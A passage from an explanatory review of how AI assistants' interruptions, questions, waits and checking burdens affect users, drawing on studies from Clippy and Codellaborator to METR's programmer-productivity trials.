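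In _042. Clippy, The F*cking Clown_, from his memoir Hardcore Software, Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office, says the hardest part was deciding when the Assistant should appear. He says the worst decision was to have it step in whenever someone began a document with "Dear", a name and the return key. It then displayed a message saying that the user seemed to be writing a letter. Anyone who accepted its help got a complicated series of screens full of options, most of which people never used.

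A person who types "Dear Maria" is almost certainly writing a letter but may not want help with it. Suppose one in ten letter writers wants help. That probability, 0.1, is far below the threshold of 0.6 in the earlier example and also below the 0.4 that came from counting clicks alone. A rule that interrupts whenever it detects the task would therefore be wrong to interrupt nine times out of ten, even if it nearly always identified the task correctly.

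Sinofsky rejects the idea that using more of the researchers' technology would have saved the Assistant. He thinks the technology was inadequate at the time, because Office had too many commands for a program to guess reliably what someone needed. Both accounts come from people defending their own work, and the Office Assistant never used Lumière's rule for interruptions, so they don't show whether that rule would have worked for millions of users. Both sides agree that the timing was a serious problem.

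Microsoft's own tests gave little warning. Sinofsky says that people who tried the Assistant in the lab praised it more often than most would now believe, although experienced users often wanted to turn it off immediately. An offer of help that seems friendly in a single session may become tiresome when users see it with every letter they write. Microsoft (2001) announced that Office XP would turn the Assistant off by default, saying the new version was so easy to use that people no longer needed the Assistant.

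### Unasked help for programmers

Language models let an assistant offer far more than a tip. *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested Codellaborator, a programming assistant that could send messages and edit code without being asked. It ran on GPT-4, a model from 2023. Current models would probably make fewer coding mistakes, but an assistant built on them would still have to choose when to interrupt.

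Codellaborator could step in when the programmer finished a block of code, ran the program, pasted several lines, wrote a comment, kept some code selected for 15 seconds or did nothing for 30 seconds. The language model then evaluated the code to determine whether to act. Each time the programmer ignored an offer made after a pause, the assistant waited 30 seconds longer before making another.

Eighteen computer science students each wrote three small programs, with up to 30 minutes per program, and used a different version of the assistant for each. The first version replied only when the student wrote a request or a comment. The second also acted unasked, but didn't show where it was working. The full version also showed the assistant's own cursor moving through the code, with a label saying what it was doing, and let students attach conversations to particular lines.

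| Version | Average time to interpret a response | Disruption (1–7) | Awareness of the AI's actions (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replied when prompted | 34.5 seconds | 1.56 | 6.56 |
| Acted unasked, no visible presence | 19.8 seconds | 4.61 | 4.17 |
| Acted unasked, visible presence | 18.7 seconds | 3.78 | 5.44 |

The clearest gain was that students using either proactive version spent over 40% less time reading a response and working out what to do with it. Pu and colleagues suggest that the help was easier to use because it arrived when it was relevant. But students took just under 17 minutes on average to finish their programs, with no significant difference between versions. They also did not spend significantly less time telling the assistant what they wanted, although several said that the prompt-only version took more effort. A measure based only on the time per response would therefore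 have shown a large saving, even though students did not finish significantly sooner.

Students found both proactive versions significantly more disruptive than the one that waited for prompts. When the assistant had no visible presence, it sometimes changed code while the student was typing or had moved on to something else. One student found the collaboration chaotic because nothing showed which part of the code had changed.

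The visible presence seems to have fixed some of this. Eight students said it helped them follow what the assistant was doing. The average disruption rating fell from 4.61 to 3.78, and the average awareness rating rose. Pu and colleagues conclude that the presence reduced disruption, but neither change was statistically significant. With only 18 students, the study could easily have missed a real improvement. It also could not separate the effect of the cursor from that of the attached conversations, because the full version introduced both. A few students found the presence distracting or thought it took up too much of the screen.

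The researchers counted 398 times when the assistant stepped in unasked. Students engaged with it in 53% of these cases, ignored it or didn't notice it in 35%, and found it disruptive in 12%. Engaging could mean adapting the suggested code or just replying to a message, so the 53% doesn't measure how often the assistant helped. As in the Lumière study, people may follow up a suggestion that doesn't help them.

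Students engaged most often with the assistant's messages after pasting several lines (73%), writing a comment (69%) or running the program (67%). Pasting code and running a program often mark a move from one step to the next. Finishing a block of code can also mark such a transition, but students ignored about half of the messages sent at that point, many of which merely acknowledged the block and offered more help. Comments caused misunderstandings because some students wrote them as notes to themselves and did not expect the assistant to treat them as instructions.

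Pauses were a bad time to offer help. Students said that when they stopped typing, they were usually thinking through a design or trying to solve a problem, whereas the researchers had assumed they had attention to spare. The students wanted to try on their own first and ask for help if they failed. They were more receptive while debugging, which made up about a quarter of all interactions but only four of the disruptions. Still, two students did not want unrequested help with errors because they feared it would introduce more.

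Half of the students came to rely on the assistant to write code and spent more time reviewing it. Some enjoyed concentrating on the overall design, and four said they still felt in control. Six students, including one of those four, worried about losing control by relying on it too much, and another of the six described "fighting against the AI" over how to plan the program. Several said they understood the finished code less well, which could make it harder to maintain. One dealt with this by giving instructions one step at a time and checking each result. Another student was not attached to the code and saw little difference between typing it and asking the AI to.

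These concerns come from interviews. Ratings of control did not differ significantly between versions, and the researchers did not test how well students understood their code. The programs were also small exercises that nobody would have to maintain. Still, the students who worried were describing structure and design decisions, which are often the ones that matter in a program.

### Letting the user choose the delay

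One way to make pauses more useful is to let people choose how long a pause should be before help arrives. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 66 people playing Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a grid to let a red car out. A third had no help. Another third could press a button and choose how many moves the AI should make. The rest chose a waiting time and a number of moves before each puzzle, and the AI made those moves whenever they had been inactive for that long.

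The AI always followed the shortest solution, so its moves were equally good in both groups, and the main difference was how the help started. Each puzzle began with a budget of $3, which fell by one cent per second and by five cents for every move the AI made. Participants received their average remaining budget as a bonus, so they had a reason not to ask for more help than they needed.

Neither kind of help led to significantly more progress than having none. People with help wasted fewer moves, but those in the timer group had significantly less money left than those who worked alone, partly because they had paid for the AI's moves. In puzzles where people used the AI, it made an average of 24 moves in the button group and 21 in the timer group. Counting actions would treat those moves as effort saved, although the players did not get significantly further with the puzzles.

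The timer group rated the AI's helpfulness and effectiveness at 5.0 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the button group. The difference was not significant until the researchers adjusted for how often people had received help or how much progress they had made. Adjusting for the money left did not make it significant. The result hints that people like help that arrives after a delay they have chosen, but it is weak evidence that they prefer it to a button.

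People in the study who pressed the button had usually just paused for longer than they did between most of their other moves, so a long pause was some evidence that they were stuck. On average, they waited 4.7 seconds before asking, while the timer group waited 7.3 seconds for help to arrive. The longer delay gave people more time to find the next move themselves, but anyone who was stuck lost time waiting.

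Whether people prefer to ask for help or have it appear unasked may depend on how they solve problems. Among participants who had no AI help, ten of the twelve who planned their moves systematically said they would prefer to ask for it, while five of the nine who worked by trial and error wanted it to appear after failed attempts. A program that only records moves can't distinguish a planner working out a long sequence from a player who has run out of ideas.

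## What interruptions and questions cost the user

In the LookOut example, the score of 0.1 for opening a calendar at a bad moment was only an illustration. To set it properly, a designer needs to know how much an interruption disrupts the user. Measured delays range from an extra half-second in a simple laboratory task to more than two hours for office workers to get back to what they had been doing. Some researchers now also try to put a number on the burden of each question asked by an AI agent, an assistant that carries out long tasks largely by itself.

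### How people lose their place

*Preparing to resume an interrupted task* (Trafton, Altmann and colleagues, 2003) divides an interruption into phases. Suppose a person is talking to a colleague when the phone rings. The ringing is the alert. The interruption lag is the time between the alert and the start of the call, which the person might use to finish a sentence or make a mental note. The person then takes the call. The resumption lag is the time between the end of the call and the person's first step in resuming the conversation.

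An assistant's question follows the same pattern. The notification is the alert, and reading and answering the question is the interruption. The resumption lag starts when the user sends the answer, so counting the keystrokes in the answer doesn't measure it.

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, offer an explanation for why returning to an interrupted task is slow. They use "goal" to mean a mental representation of something a person intends to do, such as checking the total in the third column. They argue that people remember goals in the same way as anything else, so goals fade and compete with one another. Earlier theories often assumed that the mind keeps goals in a special store that works like a stack of plates, so that when a person finishes one goal, the previous one is on top, ready to use.

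In their model, every goal has a level of activation, and the most active goal directs what the person does. Old goals remain in memory, and it takes a moment of concentration to make a new goal more active than they are. When the person turns to something else, the new goal's activation falls. To restore it, they need a cue, which is something they connected with the goal before the interruption and come across again afterwards. A cursor still in the third column might be enough.

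Trafton and colleagues give a simple formula for the part of activation that does not depend on cues:

$$\text{activation} = \ln\left(\frac{n}{\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of times the person has thought of the goal, and *T* is the number of seconds since they formed it. Suppose someone has thought of a goal six times in four seconds. Its activation is ln(6/2), or 1.10. They then spend 32 seconds on an assistant's question. The goal is now 36 seconds old, and its activation has dropped to ln(6/6), or 0. If they thought about the question six times in the last four seconds, the question has an activation of 1.10 and will stay on their mind until a cue reminds them of their own work. If they had thought of their goal six more times before turning to the question, its activation would now be ln(12/6), or 0.69, and a weaker cue would be enough to remind them of it.

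Trafton and colleagues tested whether people prepare like this when they have the chance. Seventeen employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory planned missions in a computer game about tanks. Ten times in each of three sessions, the software switched them to another task for about 30 seconds. Eight of the employees got an eight-second warning before each switch, during which the controls froze and they could only think. In the first session, the employees who got warnings resumed planning about four seconds faster. In the later sessions there was no significant difference, because those without warnings had become better at resuming.

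The warning therefore took eight seconds and saved only four, although the researchers' model suggests that a warning of one or two seconds would work as well. The experiment also shows that people can adapt to interruptions, at least when they experience the same kind thirty times over no more than two days of practice with the same game.

Longer interruptions also make people slower to resume a task, but only up to a point. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, had students program a simulated video recorder and repeatedly switched them to tracking a moving aeroplane with the mouse. In the first experiment, students took an average of 1.55 seconds to make their first click after an interruption, compared with 0.95 seconds between clicks when uninterrupted. A second experiment used interruptions of 3 to 58 seconds.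 The fitted time to resume rose from about 1.2 seconds after the shortest interruption to about 1.8 after the longest, with most of the rise in the first 15 to 25 seconds. Students also took longer to resume after interruptions that demanded more thought.

These delays were short partly because the task was easy to resume. The software put the cursor back where it had been, and the students could always see what they had to enter. Someone interrupted halfway through working out an argument has more to reconstruct.

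### Mistakes after a three-second interruption

An interruption can also cause mistakes without slowing people down. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (2014), Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick gave 300 students a task with seven steps, one for each letter of the word UNRAVEL. At each step, the students made a choice about a letter and a digit on the screen. For U, they decided whether one of the characters was underlined or in italics, for N, whether the letter was near to or far from the start of the alphabet, and for R, whether one of the characters was red or yellow. After L, they started again at U. Nothing on the screen showed which step came next, so the students had to remember.

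About every six steps, a box appeared and the students had to type a few characters into it before they could continue. One group of 100 typed two letters, which took 2.8 seconds on average. The other 200 students typed four letters or digits, which took 4.4 seconds.

The researchers counted two kinds of mistakes. A sequence error meant doing the wrong step, such as going from U straight to R. A nonsequence error meant doing the correct step but giving the wrong answer, such as pressing the key for red when the character was yellow. After the 2.8-second interruptions, students made sequence errors on 4.3% of their next steps, about twice the 2.0% rate on the steps after that. After the 4.4-second interruptions, the rate was 5.8% on the next steps, about three times the 1.8% rate on the steps after that. Nonsequence errors did not rise after either length of interruption. The interruptions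 made students more likely to lose their place, but no worse at doing each step.

The 2.8-second interruptions did not slow the next step. If the researchers had measured only time, they would have concluded that these interruptions did no harm beyond taking up 2.8 seconds. Answering a question such as "Save as a spreadsheet or a PDF?" takes about as long as one of these interruptions.

The increase is about two extra mistakes per hundred interruptions in one case and four in the other. The researchers designed the task to produce many such mistakes, and a writer can find their place much more easily from a half-written page than from a screen showing a letter and a digit. The result is more worrying when people work through a list of steps from memory, because a skipped step may leave no trace.

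### Interruptions at work

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides when an interruption ends, but at work, people who look at one message often go on to something else. In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (2007), Iqbal and Horvitz recorded how 27 people at Microsoft used their computers over two weeks, a total of 2,267 hours. Each person received an average of 4.3 email alerts and 3.2 instant-message alerts per hour.

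If someone switched to their email or messages within 15 seconds of an alert, the researchers assumed that the alert was the reason. By that rule, people responded immediately to 41% of email alerts and 71% of instant-message alerts. They then took an average of nine and a half minutes to return to any of the applications they had left for email, and eight minutes for instant messages.

People who go back to an application often flick through several windows to find the right one before they resume work, so Iqbal and Horvitz counted a task as resumed only when the person had spent more than 15 seconds in the application they had left. The resumption phase lasted another 16 and a half minutes on average after an immediate response to an email alert, and 11 minutes after an instant message. After 27% of alerts, people were in this phase for more than two hours before they returned to the window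 they had been using just before they switched.

People often did other useful work in the 26 minutes after an email alert, so that time was not all wasted. The study also cannot show how much of the delay the alerts caused, because it had no comparison period without them, and everyone interviewed said they also checked their email without being alerted. The times varied enormously, so a few very long gaps may have raised the averages a lot. Still, participants underestimated how long they spent away, which suggests that many of these detours were unplanned.

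People took significantly longer to return to a window when less than a quarter of it was visible than when more than three quarters was, which fits the idea that they need cues. An assistant that asks its question in a large window over the user's document may therefore hide the cue most likely to bring the user back.

Programmers have a lot to remember when they return to a task. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analysed about 10,000 recorded sessions from 85 programmers, counting a new session whenever someone returned after at least 15 minutes without activity in their programming software. Programmers made their first change to the code within a minute of starting in only 10% of the sessions that included any editing, and took over half an hour in about 30%.

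Programmers usually looked around the code before they changed anything. In detailed records of 12 programmers' movements, only 7% of sessions began with an edit in the place where the programmer already was. In the other sessions, programmers visited an average of seven parts of the code first.

The edit lag is a much looser measure than the resumption lag. Parnin and Rugaber did not know why people had stopped, so the breaks include lunch, meetings and work in other programs. Programmers also read code and look for bugs as a normal part of their work, and may do so for half an hour without having forgotten anything. The results show that people returning to a program often start by reading a lot, but not how much of that reading an interruption made necessary.

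### Putting a price on a question

An effort-saving measure could easily include a fixed penalty for each interruption, but that would treat necessary and unnecessary questions alike. Suppose a customer wants to return the only thing they have ever ordered from a shop. An agent doesn't need to ask them to confirm which order they mean, but if it suggests a replacement, it does need to ask whether they would accept it.

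Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, propose a user-attention cost that distinguishes between these questions. Each question costs 1, plus a surcharge for reading effort and another for avoidability:

$$\text{cost} = \sum_{q}\left[1 + \left(1 - \frac{r(q)}{20}\right) + \left(1 - \frac{v(q)}{10}\right)\right]$$

A language model judge gives each question, *q*, two scores. The readability score, *r*, runs from 0 to 20 and is high when the question is short and clear, asks for one thing and is easy to answer. The value score, *v*, runs from 0 to 10 and is high only if the task requires the answer, the user can supply it, and the agent could not have found it in the conversation or with its tools. The judge is shown the conversation up to the question but not the reply, so a sensible question doesn't lose points if the answer turns out not to matter.

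Take the librarian who is writing about Sunday opening. One assistant asks, "Which year should I compare attendance with?" Another sends a long message that ends by asking the librarian to confirm the current opening hours, which are on the library's website. The judge might score them like this:

| | Year for comparison | Current opening hours |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | 18/20 | 10/20 |
| Value | 9/10 | 2/10 |
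| Base cost | 1 | 1 |
| Reading-effort surcharge | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Avoidability surcharge | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| **User-attention cost** | **1.2** | **2.3** |

The question about opening hours costs almost as much as two questions like the one about the year.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether user-attention cost matches how people feel by having two professional annotators read pairs of conversations and pick the more tiring one. In 60 of the pairs, both conversations contained the same number of questions. Excluding ties, the annotators picked the one with the higher cost 75% of the time. The value score alone predicted their choices almost as well (73.6%), while the number of words in the questions did little better than chance (56.7%). In the other 60 pairs, the annotators picked the conversation with more questions only 62.5% of the time. Pointless questions seem to bother people more than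 long or frequent ones.

That is useful evidence, but the annotators were reading conversations between an agent and a simulated customer, so they had no work of their own for the questions to interrupt. The cost also doesn't depend on what the user is doing. A question about the comparison year has a cost of 1.2 whether the librarian is waiting for it or is in the middle of a difficult paragraph, though the experiments on resumption suggest that the actual difference between the two could be large.

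### What a limit on questions saves and loses

Zhang and colleagues then tested agents that could ask only a few questions. Eight language models acted as agents in retail, airline and telecom customer service and in online shopping. Another language model played the customer, who began with a vague request and gave details only when asked. Questions that the company's rules required, such as checking the customer's identity, did not count towards the limit. Once an agent reached the limit, it had to carry on without asking.

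With no limit, the agents asked 2.8 questions per conversation and earned an average task score of 49.4 out of 100. Limits had these effects:

| Questions allowed | Cut in user-attention cost | Points lost | Share of the task score kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 94% | 80% |

Limiting the agents to one question kept 86% of the score with about a quarter of the attention, but it gave up half of the improvement that came from asking questions. The agents would have scored about 35 without asking anything, and unlimited questions added only about 14 points.

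Questions beyond a three-question limit added about 1.8 points for each unit of user attention they used. A user who would give up more than that to save one unit is better off with the limit, while someone who wants the task done properly and doesn't mind being asked is better off without it.

Models also differ widely from the average. In the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. When Zhang and colleagues valued each unit of attention at three points, the three models that asked most efficiently did best with a limit of two or three questions, and the other five did best with a limit of one. Models that ask efficiently should therefore be allowed more questions than those that don't, though a designer who treated every question as a fault would conclude the opposite.

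An agent can also improve its questions by checking them before asking them. Zhang and colleagues built one that kept a record of everything the user had said and reviewed each question against it. Under the same limits, this lowered the measured demand on the user's attention by another 13%, while the task score fell by less than a point. The review removed 20% of the questions with a value of 4 or less, but only 5% of those with a value of 8 or more. Reviewing questions without the record worked much less well because the agent dropped good and bad questions alike.

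### When several agents share one person

Many people now run several agents at once, and the agents' questions compete for their attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation mathematically. In its main example, a manager has given each agent something to buy. One agent needs to know the longest acceptable delivery time, which may be in the records of earlier orders. In each period, the agent can search the records or do work that does not depend on the answer, such as comparing prices. It can also send the manager a question. While waiting for a reply, it can keep working or searching, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first.

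It seems natural that an agent should search the records before bothering the manager. But searching takes time away from comparing prices, whereas the manager can answer while the agent works. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the agent has one period of other work left, the manager is available half of the time, and there is a 50% chance that a single search will find the answer. Each period of delay costs 1 point, as does each question sent and each question answered. A search costs 0.1. The two plans then compare as follows:

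| | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent sends a question | 50% | 100% |
| Chance that the manager has to answer | 50% | 75% |
| Average periods until the task is finished | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| Average total cost | 3.60 | 3.55 |

Under the better plan, the agent sends twice as many questions. Asking early is worthwhile only if the agent has something useful to do while it waits. Without other work, asking first would cost 3.30 and searching first only 3.10. Being able to withdraw the question also matters, because otherwise the agent would have to stop searching once it had asked.

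The advantage in this example is small, and it comes from finishing sooner rather than from sparing the manager. If sending and answering a question each subtracted 1.1 points instead of 1, searching first would be slightly better. So the result shows that asking few questions doesn't prove that a policy is good, not that agents should generally ask more. Wang and colleagues warn against judging agents only by how rarely they ask.

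When one person manages several agents, answering one agent's question delays the answers to the others. Suppose two agents cannot continue until the manager replies, and each period of delay loses 4 points on one task and 1 point on the other. The manager should answer the more urgent question first. If the manager is available half of the time, the other agent waits two extra periods on average, which loses 2 points. A penalty for using the user's attention would leave out this loss if it were calculated for one conversation at a time.

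Answering the most urgent question first isn't always right either. In another example, an urgent task has a 75% chance of finding its answer in the records, and a less urgent one has a 10% chance. With only these two tasks, the manager should answer the urgent question. But if there is a third task that only the manager can resolve, it is better to answer the less urgent question while the search runs for the urgent one, because that search will probably succeed and leave the manager free for the third task. Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking that scores each task separately can always pick the right question.

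One proposed method estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other. On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, it came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average, and its cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three simpler rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the agents know how likely a search is to succeed and that the person's answers are always correct. It also assigns each interruption a fixed cost, although interrupting an office worker who takes 20 minutes to get back to a report should have a much higher cost than interrupting someone between tasks.

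### Waiting for an agent

An agent can take up the user's attention while it works, even if it asks nothing. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied "micro-waits", the minute or so to several minutes an agent takes to carry out a request. They interviewed 12 people who used agents every day at a large technology company. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes, although much of what it displayed was hard to follow. Eleven said they switched to other work, and seven mentioned using their phone or social media. People who stopped watching found it hard to concentrate on anything else, because the agent might finish, get stuck or need an answer at any moment.

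Waiting for an agent differs from the phone call in Trafton and colleagues' example. Someone on the phone has left one task for another and will return when the call ends, but a user waiting for an agent has to monitor it while doing something else, so the interruption starts before any alert.

Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a second chat window beside the agent's, to make better use of the wait. The user can ask questions and try out ideas there without affecting the work in progress. Sidecar also lists decisions the agent has made that the user's request left open, and suggests other possibilities. Sixteen people each did one task with Sidecar and one without. They made short videos or simple web applications, and the typical wait was a little over a minute in both cases.

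Participants spent 35% of the waiting time on other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. Their median rating for how fragmented their attention felt dropped from 6 to 3 out of 7, and the rating for how much progress they made while waiting rose from 2 to 5. But the median rating for mental demand also rose, from 2.5 to 5. Some of this demand came from thinking about the task, which participants welcomed, and some came from making sense of suggestions, especially those that ran too far ahead of what the person was considering.

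Sidecar would be a step backwards if judged by effort saved, since people did more and found it more demanding. Whether it left them worse off depends on how they would otherwise have spent the time. Ten of the sixteen were not quite happy with how they had spent the waits without it. But some people would rather rest during a wait, and one interviewee said that not every wait needs filling. The study lasted a single session with assigned tasks, and five participants said the tool's novelty was part of why it interested them.

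### When an agent guesses instead of asking

The number of questions can be a misleading measure, because it makes the manager's agent look worse for asking early, even when that is the better plan, and makes an agent look better for filling a gap in its instructions with a guess. Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026) write in *Calm Agent* that asking about every ambiguity hands the work of interpreting the request back to the user, but acting on unsupported assumptions may produce something the user does not want.

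In Zhang and colleagues' shopping tasks, each simulated shopper had about seven requirements that they did not mention at first, such as a size or a maximum price. Even agents with no limit on questions found out only 31% of these requirements. Asking too little was a bigger problem in these tasks than asking too much.

The user-attention cost does not show this, because it scores only the questions an agent asks, so an agent that asks nothing gets a perfect 0. The agent that reviewed its own questions sometimes mistook an option on a product page for one the shopper had already chosen, and so dropped a question it should have asked. With the same number of questions, it learned slightly fewer of the shoppers' requirements than an agent without the review, even though the judge rated its questions as more valuable. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both the user-attention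 cost and how much of the missing information an agent obtains.

People may not notice an agent's guess even when it matters to them. Several participants in the Sidecar study realised that their request had left something open only when they saw the list of the agent's decisions. While the agent was still working, six of them found a decision they did not want. Without the list, they would probably have found it in the finished result, if at all.

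If the librarian's assistant picks a comparison year without asking, its user-attention cost is 0, compared with 1.2 for the assistant that asks. In the shopping tasks, a wrong guess would lead to a low score, because the researchers wrote down each shopper's requirements in advance. But nobody has written down which year the librarian wants, and the librarian may not have thought about it until asked.

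## Specifying, checking and correcting the assistant's work

An agent that guesses spares the user a question but leaves them a result to check. If the librarian's assistant picks a comparison year without asking, the librarian has to notice the choice in the draft, decide whether it is right and perhaps have the tables redone. The total effort of using an assistant includes instructing it, waiting, reading, checking, repairing mistakes and getting back to other work. An assistant saves effort only when this total is less than the effort of doing the task alone. *Work Agents* (2026) recommends a similar comparison that covers all human and computing effort and whether people accepted and used the work.

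### Suggestions that save key presses but not time

Using even a single suggested word takes some effort. In *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction* (Quinn and Zhai, 2016), people copied text with a keyboard that always showed suggestions, never showed them, or showed them only when they were likely enough to be right. The suggestions saved key presses but not time, because people had to notice each one, judge it and act on it. Phone typists already look back and forth between the keyboard and their text, as *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing* (2026) points out, and a row of suggestions gives them a third place to look.

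Suppose a phone user takes 0.3 seconds per key press and 0.5 seconds to look at the suggestions, and finds the right word on every third look. Choosing it saves four key presses, or 1.2 seconds, but the three looks take 1.5 seconds, so the user presses fewer keys but finishes 0.3 seconds later. The same suggestions would save time for the man with ALS because he types far more slowly.

Reading an assistant's suggestions can also be useful in itself. Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021) asked 156 people to write emails with zero, one, three or six suggested phrases on screen at a time. Seeing several phrases made people less efficient but helped them come up with ideas. Measuring only time would count all of that reading as a loss.

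### Believed and measured savings in programming

Programmers read much longer suggestions than typists do, and researchers have timed programmers at work in randomized trials. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen programmers carried out 246 tasks in mature projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

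Before they started, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer on average with AI than without it. If the researchers had only asked the programmers how much time they saved, the study would have reported a large benefit.

Checking may have caused the delay in *Measuring the Impact*. That study does not show this by itself, but another comparison supports it. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) examined how people and agents did 16 tasks involving skills such as data analysis, writing and design. People who used AI for parts of their usual process worked 24.3% faster, while those who used it to automate the work were 17.7% slower, largely because they spent more time checking and debugging. The agents tested on their own took 88% to 97% less time than people, so an agent's speed is a poor guide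 to how long its user will need.

Both studies used tools that are now old. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial.

| Trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
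| From August 2025, new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference. METR thinks the later figures probably understate the savings, because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks that had to be done without it. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably put some people off too. Participants who ran several agents at once found it hard to report how long a task had taken, because they often worked on something else while they waited.

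METR concludes that AI was probably saving programmers more time in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much. The 19% slowdown therefore shouldn't be taken to describe current tools. The programmers' mistaken belief is harder to dismiss as out of date, because a better model doesn't obviously make people better at estimating how long they would have taken without it.

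Programmers do seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, though. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the second trial and estimated a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

The type of work also matters. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial with 96 Google engineers, which estimated that AI cut the time they spent on a complex task by about 21%, with a large margin of error. The tools were from the summer of 2024, older than those in METR's first trial.

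### Larger savings from agents

*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026) reports much larger savings on a much wider range of work. It compares two products from the AI company Perplexity. Search answers questions with cited sources, while Computer is an agent that can also run code, create documents and use other online services.

The researchers looked for people who had given both products almost the same opening request. They converted each request into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. They then sampled 10,000 of these pairs. Because the same person made nearly the same request to both products, the comparison doesn't confuse the effect of the agent with differences between users or in task difficulty.

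However, the researchers estimated people's time instead of measuring it. They assumed that a Search user would have to do by hand everything the agent did, apart from finding and reading information. They allowed 5 minutes for each command, 10 for editing a file, 15 for writing a new one and half a minute for each click in a web application. The total averaged 269 minutes per task. With the agent, the average was 36 minutes, made up of 26 minutes of running time and an assumed 10 minutes for the person to write the request and review the output. The estimated saving was 87%.

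Under this method, an agent that takes unnecessary steps appears to save more time. Six pointless commands would add 30 minutes to the estimate of how long the person would have taken alone. As a check, the researchers gave a language model only the text of each request and asked how long a skilled professional using Search would need. The model's average answer was 227 minutes, which suggests that counting actions did not inflate the total much, but this figure is also an estimate.

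The ten minutes for instructions and review are also a guess. If these really took an hour, the total would be 86 minutes and the saving 68%. The person would have to spend about four hours on instructions and review before the average saving disappeared. So the agent probably saved time on most of the longer tasks, even if 87% is too high. Yang, one of the researchers, advises readers in a summary of *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* to treat the sizes as "approximate orders of magnitude".

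The researchers have less evidence that the results were correct. They judged quality by whether the user's next message showed dissatisfaction, which it clearly did after 1.3% of the agent's responses and 2.9% of Search's. But a user who misses a mistake has no reason to complain about it. In interviews, 25 users described specific tasks and reported a median speedup of about 25 times, compared with about seven times in the main estimate. These users were comparing the agent with whatever they had done before, so both figures could be right, but METR's first trial is a reason to be cautious about the higher one.

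The study also includes a simple model of when it is worth using an agent. If a task has *s* steps, the cost of doing it is:

$$\text{cost} = f + m s$$

Here *f* is the fixed time the user spends specifying the task and reviewing the result, and *m* is the time the user spends on each step. An agent has a higher *f* than a chatbot but a lower *m*. Suppose specifying and reviewing the agent's work takes 20 minutes more, but each step takes the user two minutes less. The agent is then worth using for tasks with more than ten steps.

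This assumes that checking takes the same time however long the task is. If the user also spends a minute and a half checking each step, the saving per step falls to half a minute and the task needs more than 40 steps to save time overall. If checking a step takes two minutes, the agent never saves time. The average savings in the study suggest that people rarely check so thoroughly, or rarely need to, but the data don't show which.

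### When other people do the checking

An assistant can save its user time by giving someone else more to read. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a survey of engineers, one respondent described a point at which "time spent on prompting and reviewing exceeds the time savings". Respondents reported how many hours their own tools had saved or cost them, so their answers left out the time they spent on colleagues' AI-generated material and how demanding the work felt. Among technical users of agents, 51% said agents had lowered their mental load and 31% said agents had raised it.

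*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measures some of the work passed on to others. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before merging. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

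Active developers went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and estimated that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46. The rest of the increase affected all developers at once, and the data can't show whether AI caused it.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. The gain from starting to use AI was 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. He and colleagues note that this is consistent with the slowdown METR found in mature projects.

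The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with, and the company relied increasingly on automated reviews:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

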